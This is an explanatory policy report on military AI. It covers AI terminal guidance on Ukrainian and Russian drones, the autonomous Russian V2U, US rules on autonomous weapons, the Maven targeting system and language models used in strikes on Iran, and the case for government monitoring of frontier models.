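# Military and National Security Uses of AI, and the Case for Government Monitoring of Frontier Capabilities

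## Military AI, frontier models and what governments can see

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is the software that armed forces and intelligence services use for work that once needed a person's eyes or judgement. They use it to steer drones in the last seconds before impact, sort intercepted messages, propose targets, fly aircraft, spot engine parts that are about to fail, and attack or defend computer networks. Some of this software does one job on a cheap chip, while some comes from a few private companies whose customers also use their general-purpose models to draft letters and fix computer code.

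A defence ministry that orders a targeting program for a drone knows what it ordered, but nobody orders the abilities of a general-purpose model that way, so officials have to find out what the newest one can do. Much of the argument over how they should do this is American, as are many of the companies that build the models. The US Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, and "the Pentagon" refers to the same body under either name.

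### How a model gets its abilities

An AI model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in numbers that represent text or the pixels of an image, multiplies and adds them in successive layers using stored numbers called model weights, and outputs other numbers. At the start of training the weights are random and the output is nonsense. Software then feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, calculates how to change each weight slightly to reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text, and the right answer is the next word or piece of a word. Later rounds of training reward output that follows instructions or solves a problem a computer can check, such as code that passes its tests.

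After training, the weights stay fixed while the model runs. The model takes a request and produces a piece of a word, the software adds that piece to the input, and the calculation repeats. If a developer connects the output to a web browser or a command line and feeds the results back in, the same procedure can carry out tasks with many steps. Training a frontier model can occupy a data centre for months, but answering one request takes a tiny fraction of that computation, so an ability that was very expensive to create costs little each time it is used.

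A model built for one task can be much smaller than a frontier model. CSIS, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of officers and manufacturers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The paper describes how the Ukrainian defence industry trains small models on small datasets so that the software fits on small, inexpensive chips. Engineers can retrain such a model quickly when conditions at the front change. They collect the training data from a company's own battlefield operations, social media or the defence ministry. The model may be able to pick out a vehicle in a video frame and do nothing else. Its makers know roughly what it can do, because they chose the training examples for that one job and measured the model's performance.

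A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, so a model loses the label as better ones appear. Its developers choose the training data and the amount of computation, but they do not specify in advance what abilities it will have. For example, a model trained on large amounts of code can repair faulty programs. This requires finding flaws, which is also the first step in breaking into a computer system. Developers therefore learn much of what a frontier model can do by testing it after training, and they can miss abilities that nobody thought to test for.

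Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter it. Many companies keep their weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, so they can refuse a request, log it or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall the copies, and a user with modest skill can retrain one until it no longer refuses anything. Government officials can examine an open-weight model without permission, but so can a hostile intelligence service, and neither can rely on a company to switch the model off.

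### Human control over weapons

Autonomous weapons are usually described by whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. For a drone with a camera and recognition software, a human is in the loop if an operator marks a truck on a screen and the drone then steers itself into it. A human is on the loop if the software picks the truck and an operator who is watching can call off the attack. If the software picks the truck and nobody is watching, the human is out of the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which was first issued in 2012.

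The January 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without "further intervention by an operator". The Congressional Research Service treats supervised weapons as different from autonomous ones, but the directive's glossary includes supervised weapons in the autonomous category. A drone that chooses and attacks targets by itself is therefore an autonomous weapon under US policy, even if an operator can call off the attack.

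A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and the Pentagon is fairly strict about what counts as selecting. An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks but not "any tank of this model", because that would leave the software to find the individual targets. The Pentagon is looser about homing missiles that lock on after launch, which it still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the targets the operator chose.

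The definition also depends on intention. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that the military intends to use only against targets an operator has picked. Two drones with identical software could therefore be classified differently because their owners mean to use them differently, and an outsider who took one apart could not tell whether it was semi-autonomous.

US policy allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who sends an autonomous drone into a defined area for a limited time might therefore satisfy the rule without approving any individual strike. The Pentagon's under secretaries for policy and for research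 and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. It needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the research chief. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need", but Congress now requires notice of any waiver.

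Some of the most important military software lies outside the directive, which does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, or systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that this leaves out the software where lethal decisions are increasingly made, which combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and tells drones what to hit. The paper would count any such software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets by itself. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would similarly have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours an update over a rewrite, but concedes that no one can agree on what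 "autonomous weapons" means. The CSIS paper illustrates this difficulty, because it says in one passage that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and a few pages later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. An opinion piece published the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, still treated the update as unfinished. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text since then, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees of Congress about any change within 30 days.

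Other governments word their standards differently. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British policy uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", NATO uses "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states jointly called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. There is no international definition of an autonomous weapon, and the phrases are loose enough that two armies could follow different ones and behave identically.

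### Dual use, and who owns the technology

Governments have long experience with dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, participating states coordinate export controls on arms and on dual-use items such as sensors, lasers and avionics. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explicitly compares frontier models to dual-use goods.

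The comparison with missiles is useful up to a point. A missile is a weapon, but some of its parts are dual-use, and an export officer can ask how precise each part is, who is buying it and where it is going. A general-purpose model has no separate military part to remove or put on a control list. The same weights that help a hospital's technicians find a hole in their software will help a burglar find it, and the only difference is who asks and what happens next. Engineers also design a missile for a certain range, so they know its range before they build it, while testers have to discover how well a model can hack. Models are also easier to reproduce, because copying the weights takes a hard drive rather than a factory.

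Ownership has changed as well. The state paid for most of the strategic technology of the twentieth century, including nuclear weapons, spy satellites and stealth aircraft. Private firms built much of it, but they worked in secret, under contract, to specifications that officials had approved. Officials knew about a new capability before anyone else because they had asked for it. Frontier models come from companies that raise private money, sell mainly to commercial customers and choose their own release dates. A government that relies on public announcements will learn of a new capability at the same time as everyone else, including foreign governments, and may be slower than others to use it. In the June 5 memorandum, the White House ordered faster purchasing to close a "capability gap" between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff.

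Governments can negotiate earlier access to frontier models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the US Commerce Department, has agreements with the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI that give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for making the test results public. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, invites companies to let the government examine some models for up to 30 days before other selected organisations receive them.

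Governments could also try to restore the old arrangement. The CSIS paper on autonomy argues that industry should build the software that coordinates the military's drones but the military should own it, because something so important belongs in a private company no more than the nuclear arsenal does. That is plausible for software with a purely military use. It is much harder to see how it would work for a frontier model, whose customers are mostly civilians and whose military value is a by-product of its general ability.

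### Monitoring, testing, licensing and procurement

In debates about governments and frontier models, people often treat four separate activities as one. Suppose a company has just trained a model that can break into a well-defended corporate network without help.

Monitoring means that a government continually collects information about what AI models can do. Officials who monitor the frontier would learn about this model, compare it with earlier ones and perhaps warn the operators of power stations, but they would gain no power to stop its release. The United States already requires some monitoring of foreign AI, which is an easier case than monitoring companies at home. The June memorandum tells the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technology that threatens national security. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a Pentagon steering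 committee must also assess where adversaries' AI capabilities are heading.

Testing can involve running a model against a simulated network and counting how often it gets in. The results can inform monitoring, but a company may also test a model to decide whether to release it, and a buyer may test it to see whether it works. If a test shows that a model summarises intelligence reports reliably, officials learn almost nothing about what a criminal could do with it.

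Under licensing, a company could not release a model until the government gave permission. Executive Order 14409 does not require that permission. A law that only made testing compulsory would not require it either, since the company could still decide to release the model after seeing the results. An export control is a narrower kind of licence that applies when a technology goes abroad or to foreign nationals.

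When the government buys AI models, it acts as a customer, and its disputes with suppliers are about terms of use. In January 2026 the Pentagon moved to make its suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. In February and March, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon responded with "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. A government could win every dispute over terms of use and still not know what the next model will be able to do.

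An objection to one of the four is not necessarily an objection to the others. For example, the belief that licences would slow down useful research is not by itself a reason to oppose monitoring. Someone who holds that belief might also fear that monitoring leads to licensing, but that is a claim about how governments behave, and it needs separate evidence.

A few public bodies do most of this work. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign electronic intelligence for the United States and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and critical infrastructure operators defend their networks. CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, was previously called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, before that, the US AI Safety Institute. The Bureau of Industry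 and Security, also in the Commerce Department, administers export controls on dual-use technology such as advanced chips. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government.

What does AI do for armed forces, and how well does it do it? Do governments need to monitor frontier AI, as the researchers Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed in 2021, and if so, how much secrecy and state control over what private companies may release would that bring?

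## Drones that recognise and follow their targets

Ukrainian and Russian pilots fly small explosive drones into each other's vehicles, trenches and guns. They usually use first-person-view (FPV) drones, which they steer by watching live video from the drone's camera. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, claimed that drones now carry out more than 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure covers all drones, with or without AI. On FPV drones that have AI, the AI mainly takes over the steering near the end of the flight, when the pilot is most likely to lose the video.

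### From camera to impact

For the 2025 CSIS study of Ukraine, the researcher Kateryna Bondar examined several guidance systems, including the widely used VGI-9 and a module from the company The Fourth Law. A pilot might use such a system to hunt a truck.

On the VGI-9, the pilot enters a PIN before the mission so that Russian soldiers who capture the drone cannot use its targeting software. The pilot then flies the drone out manually, watching the video and a readout of the radio signal. Jammers flood the radio link with noise, which pushes the readout towards zero. If the readout drops on the way, the pilot levels the drone and switches on a cruise mode, which holds its altitude, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area.

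On simpler drones the pilot has to spot targets by eye, but some drones carry automatic target recognition software that searches the camera's images. The software detects possible targets, classifies each one, for example as a truck or a person, and tracks it from one image to the next. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit about the size of a bar of soap, can recognise infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air defence systems and tanks, and can lock on from 1 km away.

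The pilot decides whether to attack. To attack with The Fourth Law's system, the pilot flips one switch, which puts a red square around the target and hands control to the onboard computer. The drone is still semi-autonomous under the US definition because a person chose the target.

From then on the drone is under terminal guidance. One algorithm finds the truck in each new image, and another flies the drone. A small neural network redraws the truck's outline as the truck turns or the drone gets closer. If the truck drifts to the left of the picture, the software turns the drone left, making such corrections many times a second.

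Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A pilot who flies an ordinary FPV drone into that area loses the video and the controls just before impact. A drone that has locked on to its target keeps going without the radio link, because its camera and computer are both on board. If the link survives, a VGI-9 pilot can still adjust the drone's course towards thinner armour.

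Finally, the drone hits the truck and explodes. Operators expect it to strike within a "reasonable" radius, which usually means hitting the vehicle but not a chosen spot on it. That is good enough against a truck, but a tank may survive with damage.

Terminal guidance also helps when nobody is jamming. The video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late. A truck moving at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards a place the truck has already left. A hill or a building can also block the radio signal as the drone descends.

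Ukraine's long-range drones use autonomy earlier in the flight. The Lyutyi, which has reportedly carried out up to 80% of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, can fly parts of its route on its own, but an operator mostly steers the final approach by hand. Ukrainian officials would not tell CSIS how the operator stays in contact with a drone more than 1,000 km away.

### Why small models are enough

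Following a truck is much easier for software than recognising one. Once the pilot has locked on, the software only has to find the same patch of the image again a fraction of a second later. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, gives the extreme example of the Molniya, a Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood. It follows whatever moving, high-contrast shape the operator locked onto, without classifying it. The first version reportedly cost about $300.

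Recognition takes more computation, but the drone has to distinguish so few kinds of target that a small model on a cheap chip is enough. The model has to run on the drone itself because jamming would cut it off from a remote server. The Fourth Law's module, which includes a camera and a small computer, costs $50 to $100. A drone doesn't need a language model to follow a truck, though Russian developers adapt foreign open-weight language models for other military software.

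Getting the right training images is harder. In 2022, volunteers who later became the Ukrainian defence ministry's Avengers team trained recognition models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads. When the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, their columns stopped driving past those cameras and the models became much less useful. Drone footage showed the vehicles from different angles and at different sizes and resolutions, so the team needed new data.

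Avengers wrote labelling rules so that volunteers and companies would mark up footage in the same way, and combined the labelled footage into one large dataset. A drone manufacturer can ask for the part of the dataset that matches its drone's camera and flying height, and train a model on it inside the ministry's secure system. The team keeps a separate set of test images, which includes tanks in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. A model that has only memorised its training images will do badly on these. The team found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were more accurate than a single model for all footage.

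When Russian crews adopt a new kind of camouflage, engineers update the drones' model by collecting and labelling footage of it, training the model further, checking it against test images and loading the new weights onto the next batch of drones. A drone that encounters the camouflage before the update will probably keep making the same mistake. Kronshtadt, a Russian drone manufacturer, offers a system called Mushtra-E that automates this update cycle for air bases and field units.

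### How often guided drones hit

Ukrainian officers and manufacturers told CSIS that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. A strike now often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Recognition software works at about 1 km in combat, up from 300 metres, and at 2 km in ideal conditions. New operators can learn the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

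These numbers come from interviews. People in several organisations agreed on the hit rates, which gives them some support, but some of the interviewees make drones or guidance systems for a living. The study reports no test comparing the hit rates of guided and unguided drones against the same targets.

How much guidance helps also depends on the pilot. Front-line operators put the usual success rate for cheap FPV drones at 10 to 15%, but highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. Guidance might double an expert's hit rate and multiply a beginner's by five or more. If the figures are right, a soldier with a day's training and a guidance module can now outperform an expert without one, which matters a great deal to an army short of experts.

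A simple calculation illustrates why commanders care about guidance. If each drone hits with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n drones all miss is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For unguided drones with p = 15%, nine drones give a 77% chance of a hit and ten give 80%. For guided drones with p = 75%, one drone gives 75% and two give 94%. A commander who wants at least an 80% chance therefore needs ten unguided drones or two guided ones, which is close to what the interviewees reported.

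In practice the attempts are not independent. Ten drones attacking one truck on the same afternoon face the same fog, jammer and camouflage, and if they run the same model they also share its mistakes. Suppose guided drones hit 90% of the time on five days out of six and never hit on the sixth, because of fog. The average is still 75%, but two drones sent on the same day have only an 82.5% chance of at least one hit. Sending twenty barely helps, because they all miss on the foggy day. The first attack can also change the odds for the next one. A near miss may send the truck under cover, or damage may leave it stationary and easier to hit.

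Few Ukrainian pilots were equipped with guided drones in 2024. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built. Newer figures mostly cover how many drones the two armies use, and it is unclear whether the hit rate is still 70–80% after the Russian countermeasures introduced since then.

### Decoys, bad weather and mistaken identity

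Drones can lock onto the wrong object, and they sometimes fail to follow the target they have locked onto. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a more expensive Russian attack drone, locks onto an armoured vehicle and then swerves at the last moment into a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw". The manufacturer's drones had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away.

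That is hard to reconcile with a recognition range of 1 km, or with the claim that the VGI-9 can hit vehicles moving at 80 km/h. Different cameras may explain part of the gap, since many FPV drones still use cheap, low-resolution analogue video. But a manufacturer's admission that the technology works badly is perhaps more believable than another's claim that it works well.

Both armies use inflatable tanks and fake artillery as decoys. The CSIS study presents recognition software as a way to spot decoys that fool the human eye, but it also lists decoys among the most pressing problems for that software. Both could be true, because a model trained on recent footage may pick up details that a tired operator misses, while one trained on older footage may attack a decoy. Fog, rain, snow and darkness make ordinary and infrared cameras less useful, and dense towns confuse both the software and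 trained pilots.

Attacking the wrong people is a worse mistake than wasting a drone. ZIR's labels include civilian cars and minivans, and soldiers at the front drive both. Ukraine and Russia also use many of the same Soviet tank designs. A pilot cannot tell from a label such as "minivan" or "tank" who is inside, and if the drone has no pilot, there is no person to question who is inside before it strikes.

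### Cable or software

Fibre-optic drones are an alternative to terminal guidance for overcoming jamming. Each drone unrolls a thin cable behind it and sends its video through the cable, so there is no radio signal to jam. The cable's weight reduces the explosives the drone can carry and shortens its flight, but the pilot can see and steer until impact without relying on recognition software. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that fibre-optic drones make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, but this is a large shift towards a technology that needs no AI.

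The Institute for the Study of War anticipated that shift in June 2025, when it argued that neither side had used AI drones at scale, that both had turned to fibre-optic cable because machine vision was not ready, and that talk of an immediate AI drone revolution was premature. The National Guard's figures suggest that the institute was right about the cable.

The institute's claim about scale now needs more qualification. According to Bondar, machine-vision terminal guidance is standard on every mass-produced version of the Molniya. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets. The institute also thought the Kremlin's growing control over volunteer groups might hold Russian developers back, but volunteers designed the Molniya in garage workshops, and the state then paid to mass-produce it.

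However, the institute did not count machine vision alone as full AI, because an operator still has to pick the target. The main evidence on whether drones that pick their own targets are flying in large numbers concerns a Russian drone called the V2U.

### The V2U

It is hard to tell from video whether a drone is flying itself. The Lancet's manufacturer published footage of one hitting a fast Ukrainian naval drone and credited the Lancet with great precision in its final approach. Ukrainian specialists told Bondar that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. Captured hardware is better evidence, because an operator cannot control a drone that has no equipment for receiving commands.

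The V2U carries up to 3 kg of explosives over 40 to 60 km, and a petrol-engined version flies more than 100 km. V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, through which an operator could have sent commands. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or any other external communication system, so nobody could have approved a target after takeoff.

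The V2U carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer designed to run neural networks, and reportedly uses YOLOv5, a freely available model that finds objects in images. Some of that computing power presumably goes to navigating by camera without satellite signals. A drone with no radio could be flying to coordinates that someone entered before launch, but it would then have little need for software that finds vehicles.

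Observers have also reported V2Us choosing targets in flight. In May 2025 a group of seven reportedly detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, left its planned route, circled, and then attacked. Bondar treats this as evidence of autonomous target selection, but an operator might have redirected the group, since V2Us from the following two months still had modems. However, the Institute for the Study of War's June 2025 paper describes what appears to be the same drone and reports that no operator had to authorise the final strike.

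Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", which seems right for the later V2Us. They would also be autonomous weapons under the US directive, and they may not be rare. In mid-2025 Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day of the drones that the institute described, in test groups of two to six. That rate would mean 900 to 1,500 drones a month, more than the number of Lancets in September 2025. If the reports are right, the institute's claim that nobody was using AI drones at scale was already doubtful when published.

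The V2U's software reportedly picks out vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion, none of which reliably distinguishes an army lorry from a bus. Bondar reports that Russia has kept developing the drone despite civilian casualties, but does not say how many. Operating without a radio protects a drone from jamming but also prevents its operator from calling it back.

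Ukrainian companies also want to automate steps that people now perform. The Fourth Law plans to add automatic targeting, and ZIR's makers are working on a drone that can fly out, find a target and attack it. In May 2025 Fedorov announced a carrier drone that releases two FPV drones up to 300 km away, and said it could find and strike targets autonomously. The Institute for the Study of War considered it unclear how autonomous it really was. The Ukrainians who spoke to CSIS still expected a person to decide whether to attack.

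### Swarms and American chips

A swarm, in the strict sense, is a group of drones that share information and change their plans together, without a pilot for each one. By early 2025 Ukrainian forces had tried this only in small experiments. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, dozens of ground robots and FPV drones attacked Russian positions without infantry, but people operated the machines remotely.

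The V2U may be closer to a real swarm. Six or seven of them can fly in formation at staggered heights, with different markings on their wings. When air defences shoot one down, the rest reportedly take evasive action and regroup. Bondar suggests that the onboard cameras use the markings to tell the drones apart, so that the group can coordinate without radio, but acknowledges that this is an inference from images. Russian companies have also promised swarms before. In 2021 Kronshtadt presented plans for an aircraft called Grom that would direct up to ten small drones, and in 2024 it had only a new airframe to show.

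The V2U's Nvidia computer is an American design, and this is typical. Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a public database of parts from captured Russian weapons, with more than 5,350 entries in January 2026. In it, Bondar counted 705 drone parts that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies headquartered in the United States made 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory units and 38% of the sensors, or about 56% of the total. Chinese companies made less than 9%.

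The count of 705 includes every part that could run AI in theory, as well as sensors such as gyroscopes, which any drone needs to stay level, so it doesn't show how many parts were actually running AI. It also doesn't show that American companies sold the parts to Russia, since most are ordinary commercial electronics and restricted chips have reached Russia mainly through China since 2022. Export controls have clearly not stopped Russia from getting enough of them to build the V2U.

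### Treaty talks and the American build-up

Governments have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. On November 21, 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a conference in Geneva without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention works by consensus, and opponents of the mandate included the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Government experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The opponents seem to be in a minority. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution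 on October 29. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 states as supporters, although JURIST says that number includes states that are merely open to negotiations. Even a binding treaty would be hard to enforce, because autonomous and semi-autonomous drones can be identical inside.

The United States plans to buy drones in much larger numbers. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports Hegseth's conclusion from Ukraine that no single type of drone wins wars and that the military needs a system built to adapt. This fits Ukraine's experience with recognition models, which soon become outdated if nobody retrains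 them.

The command does not exist yet. A team called Project Agincourt is supposed to bring it to initial operational capability by October 1, 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, published the team's timetable from a November 30 memo. The team was due to send the armed forces guidance, including on careers in robotics, by December 4. It must discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by December 31, and the Pentagon is to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but if Congress does not act, the team's fallback is for Hegseth to delegate existing powers.

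Hegseth also wants about $50 billion in one-off funding for autonomous and robotic systems. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, noted that this may not all go on drones and is separate from the $53.6 billion for the Drone Dominance initiative in the Pentagon's 2027 budget request. Of the $53.6 billion, $16.9 billion would buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion would pay for defences against them, and only $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy".

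The Pentagon aims to go from thousands of autonomous weapons to millions. The Army plans to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, while Ukraine built nearly six times as many drones in 2024 alone. The Army's budget is roughly $2,900 per drone, so a guidance module at The Fourth Law's prices would add less than 4% to the cost of each.

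## Software that analyses intelligence and proposes targets

The US armed forces now use the Maven Smart System for much of the work of identifying drone and missile targets. Maven is a decision-support system, which means it gathers information and recommends actions but leaves the decision to a person.

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. By May 2025 the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users. Palantir claims the number doubles every six months, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* uses that claim to estimate about 80,000 users a year later.

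### How Maven produces a target

Maven takes in drone video, satellite photographs, radio signals picked up by aircraft, radar data and written reports. Several of these may cover the same object, such as a missile launcher beside a warehouse. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected its version to 179 data sources by 2024.

Image models search the pictures for objects they have learned to recognise. The models do the same kind of automatic target recognition as some drones, but they don't have to fit on a drone's chip. When a model finds the launcher, a yellow box appears around it on an analyst's screen, and the analyst can confirm or reject the label.

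The software also puts the video, the radio signals and the reports on one map, so the analyst can see that they all point to the same warehouse. Before Maven, analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different rooms. Drew Cukor, the project's first director, said people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

Maven ranks possible targets by priority. When an officer selects one, an algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it, using the distance, the fuel needed and the time to strike. The officer then uses the same program to choose a weapon, order the strike and watch the result.

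Drones and satellites record far more imagery than people can review, which is the main reason for having software review it first. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. At that rate, Maxar's customers would need about 31,000 analysts to keep up.

Maven's image models identified objects with roughly 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, the models' accuracy fell below 30%. CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically since then but gives no newer accuracy figure.

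A correct label can still lead to a terrible decision. In October 2019, while US special forces were raiding the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the vehicle was carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim.

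### What the language model does

Image models find the launcher, while a language model mostly works with text and lists of the image models' detections. An officer can ask it to summarise a stack of reports, search for earlier activity at the warehouse or draft a plan. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, said that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. Another tool helps officials work out which intelligence they may share with allies.

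Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it was the language model inside Maven when the Iran war began. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude in the war for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". "Target identification" could mean anything from summarising reports about a known base to proposing a new target. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the Trump administration acknowledged, in a lawsuit over one of Elon Musk's data centres, that it had also used Musk's model Grok to enable strikes on Iran.

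A language model's mistakes can be harder to spot than an image model's. An analyst can check an image model's yellow box against the picture underneath it, but a false sentence in a fluent summary looks just like a true one, so the analyst has to check it against the original reports. *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026) describes an intelligence analysis that a person wrote using false claims from an AI model. It is hard to judge from a secondhand account whether the analysis really brought the US and China close to war, but the false claims got past at least one analyst.

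### Speed and staffing

The best-known figures on staffing come from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It examined how the US 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in its Scarlet Dragon exercises. The corps showed that about 20 people could match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history.

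The apparent hundredfold saving in labour comes from comparing an exercise with a war. The 20 people also relied on others who built the software, labelled its training data and collected the intelligence, and it is unclear how many of the 2,000 did similar supporting work. The study is good evidence that Maven saves a lot of labour, but much weaker evidence for a saving of 99%.

Later claims mostly concern speed. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that image models had made targeting ten times faster and language models another five times faster. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. An Air Force general credited AI with getting threat warnings to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*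 (2026). That could easily save a crew's life, but passing on a warning is much simpler than deciding whether a building is a military target.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but Cooper called the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The two comparisons may measure different things, but neither isolates Maven's effect, because the number of strikes also depends on the aircraft and missiles available and how long planners have had to prepare.

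US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Maven can help an army hit more targets, but a president can't use it to find out whether hitting them will end the war.

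### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school shares a block with buildings that the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard used, and it was once part of the same base. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182.

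President Trump initially suggested that Iran could be to blame. But by March 11, a preliminary US military investigation had found that an American Tomahawk missile hit the school by mistake, officials told The New York Times (2026). Officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two sources who spoke to Reuters (2026) also pointed to outdated data. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, but there is little doubt that it carried out the strike, and old intelligence is the best-supported explanation.

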